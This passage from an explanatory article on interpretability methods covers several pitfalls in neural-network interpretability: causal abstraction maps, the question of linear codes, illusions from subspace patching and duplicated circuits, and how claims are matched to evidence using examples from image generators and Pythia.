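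#### Restricting the map

Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that, so they need another reason to expect linear codes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because most studies search only with linear maps. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols are a clear exception to linear coding, so toy models don't necessarily have simpler codes than large ones.

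In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfectly accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues count this in favour of linear codes, but admit they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

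#### Testing on new kinds of input

Testing on held-out inputs helps only if those inputs differ enough from the training examples. The non-linear maps in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments worked on new examples of the same kind, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for the inputs considered, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on other inputs.

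Wu and colleagues' tests of Alpaca in new situations were useful for the same reason. For an image generator, a researcher could fit a map for position using houses and cars, then test it on animals against different backgrounds. Running the same procedure on a generator with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the map.

### Misleading directions and rival circuits

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues that warns of an "interpretability illusion" when researchers patch a subspace (one or a few directions in a layer).

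Patching a direction can make a network seem to use information it ignores. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when an object is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and the second is always 0. The rest of the network reads only the second neuron, so it never uses the position. Now take the activations for an object on the left, $(-1, 0)$, and replace their component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ with that of an object on the right, $(1, 0)$. The result is $(0, 1)$. The change in the second neuron changes the output, so the diagonal seems to control position.

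A simple check in this case is to replace both neurons, which gives $(1, 0)$ and has no effect on the output. If patching a whole layer has no effect but patching one direction in it changes the output, the smaller patch has probably created a state that real inputs don't produce. Some of the Alpaca study's researchers have offered counterarguments to Makelov and colleagues, so it is disputed how far the warning undermines subspace patching.

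Several explanations may also fit equally well. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) show that many algorithms can match the same network. Duplicated components alone can cause a similar problem for circuits, for example when components A and B both carry an object's position and the generator puts the object on the right if either one signals "right".

When the object starts on the left of the picture, patching either A or B alone moves it to the right. Two researchers could therefore report different circuits, both with sound evidence. When the object starts on the right, disabling either component alone changes nothing, so neither is necessary.

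Joshi and colleagues recommend trying both to restore the behaviour and to destroy it. This would expose the duplication, but it wouldn't justify calling either component *the* circuit for position. The problem also affects comparisons between models. If a search returns A in a small model and the counterpart of B in a large one, the circuits will seem to differ even if both models work the same way. Using one search procedure for all the models, as Tigges and colleagues did for Pythia, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

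### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues organise these problems using a ladder of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, or which things occur together. The next is intervention, or what happens when someone changes something. The highest is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. The table applies their approach to image models.

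| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts position from the code | The code contains information about position | The decoder uses that information |
| A few SAE features reconstruct a layer's activations | The activations have a sparse description | No other description would do as well |
| Changing a component moves the object | This change affects position in the images tested | The component controls position in normal use |
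| Patching a circuit restores the behaviour | The circuit is sufficient under that test | The circuit is necessary, or is the only one |
| Swaps between inputs match a simpler causal model | The model predicts those swaps, given the kind of map allowed | The network follows the same algorithm on other inputs |

A researcher might ask whether a car in a generated image would still have been on the right if a certain feature had been inactive. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone can't answer such counterfactual questions, because the researcher also needs a model of everything that should stay fixed. This may be less of an obstacle for an image generator when the question concerns a specific activation, because the researcher can keep the prompt, the starting noise and the weights the same and rerun the network with only that activation changed. It is much harder to say what the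 picture would have been if the generator had "not represented position", because that doesn't specify which activations to change or what values to give them.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports. A typical example is saying that a model "encodes" a property when the evidence shows only that a classifier can predict it.

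The figure is approximate. A language model made the original ratings with human oversight, and a more automated run of the same model gave 41.9%. Seven language models agreed only moderately about how strong the wording was. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

They also point out that different uses require different degrees of uniqueness. Editing a single item of knowledge may require identifying an individual feature, while steering a model may require only the right group of dimensions. The same distinction applies to position in an image generator. The claim that two directions together carry an object's location can hold whether they correspond to left–right and up–down or to the diagonals. Drawing an arrow from "horizontal position" to one particular dimension requires evidence that rules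 out the diagonals.
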